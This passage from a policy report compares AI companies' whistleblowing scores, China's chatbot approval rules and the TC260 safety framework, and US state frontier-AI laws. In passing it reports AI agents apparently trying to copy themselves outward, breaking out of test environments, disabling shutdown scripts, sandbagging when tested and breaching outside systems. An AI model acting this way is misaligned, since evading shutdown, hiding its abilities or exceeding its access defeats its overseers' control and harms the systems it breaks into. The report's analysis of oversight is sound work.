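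The missing details matter because the team's explanation may be wrong. On the forum LessWrong, *sfv's shortform* describes the episode as a possible attempt by the model to copy itself to an outside computer. A commenter objected that such a connection is of little use to an agent already inside Alibaba's cloud but very useful to an outside attacker. The agent might have unknowingly installed a malicious software package. In that case, the traffic would still have coincided with the agent's actions, so the timestamps alone can't show whether the team's explanation is right.

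Z.ai published a list of vulnerabilities that its models had found in other people's software, which is different from reporting harm that the models had done. It later took the list down, although it said every flaw on it was already public. If China's rules on vulnerabilities were the reason, they could also limit incident reports, since a full account of a break-in usually has to describe the flaw that the agent used.

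### What a good whistleblowing policy contains

Companies choose which incidents to publish, so employees who think a company is hiding something need a safe way to report it. Of the companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company keeps its broader whistleblowing policy internal.

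The Future of Life Institute scored the companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, most of them based on international standards. It used survey answers and codes of conduct as well as published policies, and gave a zero wherever it found no information.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
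| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety concerns | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A good policy protects former employees and contractors as well as current staff. It lets people report anonymously and exchange messages with the investigators, and it has a separate route for complaints about senior executives. It bans specific forms of retaliation, sets deadlines for replies and exempts safety concerns from confidentiality agreements. An AI company's policy should also cover breaches of its safety framework and attempts to mislead outside evaluators.

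None of the companies does all of this. Anthropic is the only one with full marks for anonymous two-way reporting, but it scores zero for a separate route for complaints about executives. OpenAI scores zero for anonymous two-way reporting and gets full marks for the separate route. It is also the only company with any credit for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days. If each of the 29 points counts equally, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all score 5.8 or 5.9, so their order means little.

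Even the best whistleblowing policies score close to zero on checking that the system works. This part covers statistics on reports and their outcomes, record-keeping, staff training and independent audits. Meta got full marks for training, and every other score in this part is zero. No company scored any points for monitoring retaliation in the year after an investigation, either. Some companies may do these things privately, but they could publish statistics on reports, as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens do every year.

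The Chinese scores are based on very little information. Alibaba got its 0.5 for a general code of ethics. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions in the institute's survey, and DeepSeek didn't return the survey. The institute notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, so employees there have less protection if their company has no policy.

### When conduct and policy diverge

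Meta received full marks for its rules against retaliation. But it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she violated an agreement she signed when she left. The institute had given Meta a zero on whether it exempts safety concerns from such agreements, so in this respect the detailed scores are a better guide to its conduct than the overall score.

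Alibaba's code of ethics promises that employees who report misconduct won't suffer retaliation. In 2021, an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, saying the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, but months later it also fired her, accusing her of spreading false information. It dismissed ten other employees who had publicised the case inside the company.

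Other cases are less clear. OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, but the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination. A Google sales employee in Britain said the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager, but a judge dismissed all her claims. An accusation on a company's record therefore doesn't prove retaliation, and few of these cases concern the dangers of AI.

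The institute found no whistleblowing cases, disputes over confidentiality agreements or leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Their employees might have nothing to complain about, but the institute would also find no cases if employees didn't notice problems, didn't dare to raise them or didn't get the news outside the company.

Suppose two companies each have a 50% chance of hiding a serious safety problem. The first has protected reporting channels, and a hidden problem there would have a 60% chance of becoming public within a year. The second has no such channels, and the chance there is 5%. If no problem becomes public within a year, the probability that one is hidden falls to about 29% at the first company but only to about 49% at the second.

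The figures are invented, but DeepSeek and Z.ai probably resemble the second company more than the first. If they published a policy and the number of reports they receive each year, their clean records would be more convincing.

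## Legal duties: telling the regulator and telling the public

In China, companies have to show a regulator that their chatbots give acceptable answers. California requires the largest developers to tell the public how they handle the risk of a catastrophe, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 2027. One argument that the indices treat Chinese companies unfairly is based on this difference.

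### How a chatbot gets approved in China

China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company has to assess the chatbot's security and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company that only uses a new model internally has no public service to file.

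For the assessment, companies follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it. The standard is not mandatory, but the Future of Life Institute explains that regulators refer to such standards when they judge whether a company has met its binding duties.

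The company's first step is to sample each source of training data before collecting from it. It can't use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and it has to keep records of the data it collects. Alibaba got no point on the Transparency Index for disclosing how it acquired its data, but a company that follows the standard should have much of that information on file.

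Next, the company tests the chatbot's answers with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and culture.

The company then submits its assessment through the CAC's provincial office. The CAC publishes the names of the services that complete the process, but not their assessments. Users learn the service's purpose and limitations, which personal information it collects and, in summary, which models and algorithms it uses. The standard doesn't require the company to show users any test results.

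Other duties continue after launch. Under rules from 2025, companies have to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Under the standard, they should also monitor what users type, handle complaints and reassess the model after an important update.

China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents give most companies four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial regulator. A separate set of guidelines from September 2025 explains how to classify and respond to AI incidents, but it doesn't explicitly address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. An agent that brought down a company's network could count as a cybersecurity incident, but a model that deceived its testers without damaging anything probably wouldn't.

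The Future of Life Institute lists penalties including fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, removal from app stores and loss of a company's licence. But the standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### What the 31 risks leave out

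The standard groups the 31 risks as follows:

- Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting people to overthrow the state to promoting terrorism or pornography.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination.
- Five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy or reputation.
- Two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice.

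None of the 31 mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Instructions for making a weapon would probably count as endangering national security, so a model could lose marks for giving them. But the assessment measures a model's answers to questions, and a company can pass without finding out what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

A 90% pass mark is also low for severe dangers. Suppose a company asks a model 2,000 questions, 50 of them about terrorism. If the model fails those 50 and no others, it scores 97.5% and passes the main test, though the separate test of refusals might reveal the problem.

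The Future of Life Institute looked for other Chinese rules on severe risks and found no binding national one. Shenzhen requires companies to assess high-risk AI applications in advance, but it doesn't specify the risks, and the rule doesn't apply to the Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba models that the institute considered. A draft standard from Shanghai lists weapons development, deception and self-replication among a model's possible dangerous abilities, but calls for tests only of whether the model can help with cyberattacks. The standard would be voluntary even in its final form.

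### Loss of control in the 2026 framework

Chinese officials do discuss these risks. On 14 September 2026, TC260, a national standards committee, released version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee wrote it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns about loss of control, saying that models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. It also describes models breaking out of a test environment and into real systems. This fits the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face,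 though the framework names no company.

The committee also writes that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether it advances faster than their ability to predict and control it. One of the framework's five principles includes keeping AI under human control at all times.

Version 3.0 also covers the weaknesses of open-weight models, which many Chinese companies release. TC260 acknowledges that people can remove or bypass the safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders can't easily check their safety rules.

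The framework is guidance that companies don't have to follow. Zhao says it asks developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to watch. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV in September 2026 that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulation.

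In a May 2026 policy, the Chinese government named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China has also started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which could matter more than the framework because a regulator can't easily punish a company for failing to "improve" without specific requirements to measure it against.

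Not all Chinese experts consider loss of control over human-level AI an urgent problem. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term.

### What American states require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report summarises the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps the company took to follow its framework.

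The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost more than $1 billion, in a single incident. The definition covers help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developer's control, none of which are among China's 31 risks.

Under SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework, and the law sets no limit on acceptable risk. The company can leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken security, but it can't make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. Breaking a safety promise can therefore have legal consequences. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

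Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent hurt nobody, so it probably wouldn't have qualified. The public doesn't automatically see these reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

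Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and requires similar transparency reports. It will also be the first state law to make large frontier developers hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. The audits could fill that gap if auditors examine the tests themselves as well as the paperwork.

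The federal government has a separate arrangement, but much less about it is public. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and restored access on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

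Outsiders can't tell which tests the government runs or what would make it object to a release. In early November the administration was still refusing to disclose information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

### Do these rules reach Chinese developers?

California's thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, so a Chinese company could meet them. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, but it hasn't disclosed how much computing power it used for its largest models. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 chips in about two months. Even at full speed, those chips would have supplied less than a quarter of the computing power California's threshold requires. DeepSeek's newer V4 may have used more.

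A state would also struggle to fine a company with no offices or assets in the United States. For now, SB 53 mainly affects American developers.

The EU's AI Act reaches further. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, even if it releases the weights for free.

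The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it promise to run state-of-the-art evaluations, which can include human uplift trials, and to report to the EU's AI Office. They have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included no Chinese company, and Meta had refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it complies.

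| Document | Who sees it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese security assessment | the CAC | the 31 risks, mostly about content and people's rights |
| Chinese service information | users | purpose, limitations, models used, personal data |
| Chinese incident report | the authorities | serious cybersecurity incidents |
| California safety framework and transparency report | the public | catastrophic risks |
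| California incident report | the state government | mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophes |
| EU framework and model report | the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | systemic risks |

### The argument that the indices are unfair

The case for Chinese developers has three premises, although people who make it often leave out the last:

1. The indices reward companies for publishing information voluntarily.
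2. Chinese companies report to a regulator instead.
3. The regulator checks for the same dangers that American companies write about.

If all three were true, a low score would mostly show that a company works under a different system, so it would be wrong to conclude from it that the company is less safe.

The Future of Life Institute accepts part of this argument, writing that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators have different expectations. It also says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises, which are common in America, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China. That doubt is reasonable, since four American companies have weakened their promises to pause.

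### Do the indices reward voluntary publication?

Mostly, yes. Even the AI Safety Index, which also uses benchmark results and survey answers, relies heavily on published documents.

Publication is no longer entirely voluntary in the United States, which in one way strengthens the complaint. Reviewers can give Anthropic credit for a risk summary that California requires it to publish, but they can't read the assessment that China requires Alibaba to send to the CAC.

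California's SB 53 doesn't explain most of the gap between American and Chinese developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks and system cards long before the law took effect, and the latest Transparency Index scores, from 2025, also predate it. xAI is American too, but it scores lower on the AI Safety Index than the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba.

Some indicators suit Western companies better. One is whether a company has reported on its safety practices under the Hiroshima Process of the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China. Another is whether it has signed the EU's code. A Chinese company has little reason to report to a forum that excludes its government, and readers can learn almost nothing about how safe its models are from its refusal.

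These two indicators have little effect on the results, though. Like the two about the institute's own work, they would be worth about 0.13 points of the overall score under even weighting, compared with the 1.54 points by which DeepSeek trails Google DeepMind.

Reviewers also received summaries of Chinese law, which help correct for the difference. The institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". This suggests that reviewers gave the companies credit for their legal duties.

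### Do Chinese companies report to a regulator instead?

Chinese developers report to regulators who can inspect their training data and algorithms, and they can't legally launch a public chatbot until they have completed the required steps. California can't stop a company from releasing a model just because officials object to the risk assessment. Chinese developers may well face closer checks than American ones on political content, discrimination and privacy.

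American companies also give governments information that the public never sees. Under SB 53, they regularly give the state of California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI versions of their models with some safeguards switched off. Companies that sign the EU code send their reports to the AI Office. The indices therefore leave out private disclosures in both countries.

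A company that reports to a regulator can also publish, as Z.ai's hacking scores for GLM-5.3 and the Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations show.

Relying on a government to pass information on also has a drawback. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who researches technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, says China takes AI risk seriously. But she expects it would withhold information about a major security incident, judging by its response to COVID-19. People in other countries who use Chinese models would then have no regulator's report to read.

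### Does the regulator check for the same dangers?

This premise did not hold under the rules in force when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence. A company could pass the assessment in GB/T 45654-2025 without testing whether its model can help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or avoid human control. The CAC may ask for more in private, but the institute found no binding national rule that requires more.

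State testing doesn't clearly fill the gap either. The first version of CAICT's safety benchmark, from April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity. According to ChinAI, the update for early 2025 reported only how often models made things up. CAICT may have run the other tests without publishing the results, in which case outsiders can learn no more from CAICT than from the companies.

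China may introduce rules on severe risks. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its reviewers saw a summary of version 2.0 of China's framework rather than version 3.0. In October, Chinese legal experts were discussing draft AI laws, according to AI Safety in China. If China required tests for deception or loss of control, a future index would have good reason to credit companies for passing them, even if the full results stayed private.

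### What low scores say about safety

Without the third premise, the argument explains why Chinese companies publish less about their safety work, but it doesn't show whether they do enough of it. A low score doesn't prove that a company neglects severe risks, as Z.ai's survey answers about internal monitoring showed. But if a regulator doesn't require companies to work on those risks, being regulated is weak evidence that they do.

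The Asia Society reports that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, which is discouraging. A company with that attitude will probably work thoroughly on the 31 risks and much less on dangers the rules don't cover.

The institute's reviewers were harsher and called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity" for a company that builds highly advanced AI. That is a little unfair to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which helped write the national standard and so have some influence over the rules they follow. It is a fairer criticism of how they prepare for the most severe risks, because the government's guidance on those isn't binding and the companies have published no plan of their own.

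Scarce computing power could be another reason for limited testing. American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and TC260 lists such restrictions among the risks to AI safety. A company that is short of chips may prefer to use them for training and serving customers, especially when testing an agent can take hours per task.

This justifies running small test programmes more than it justifies publishing no results. Asking a model a few hundred questions about virology takes very little computing power compared with training it. Z.ai also had enough computing power to test GLM-5.3 on 869 hacking tasks, with a limit of six hours each, and it published the scores.

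Chinese companies could answer part of the criticism with almost no extra work by publishing a summary of what they already send to the CAC, including the number of test questions, the pass rate for each of the 31 risks and the date of the last assessment. Readers could then see how much safety work the indices have missed. They would still learn almost nothing about the risks of biological weapons or loss of control, because assessing those would take new tests.
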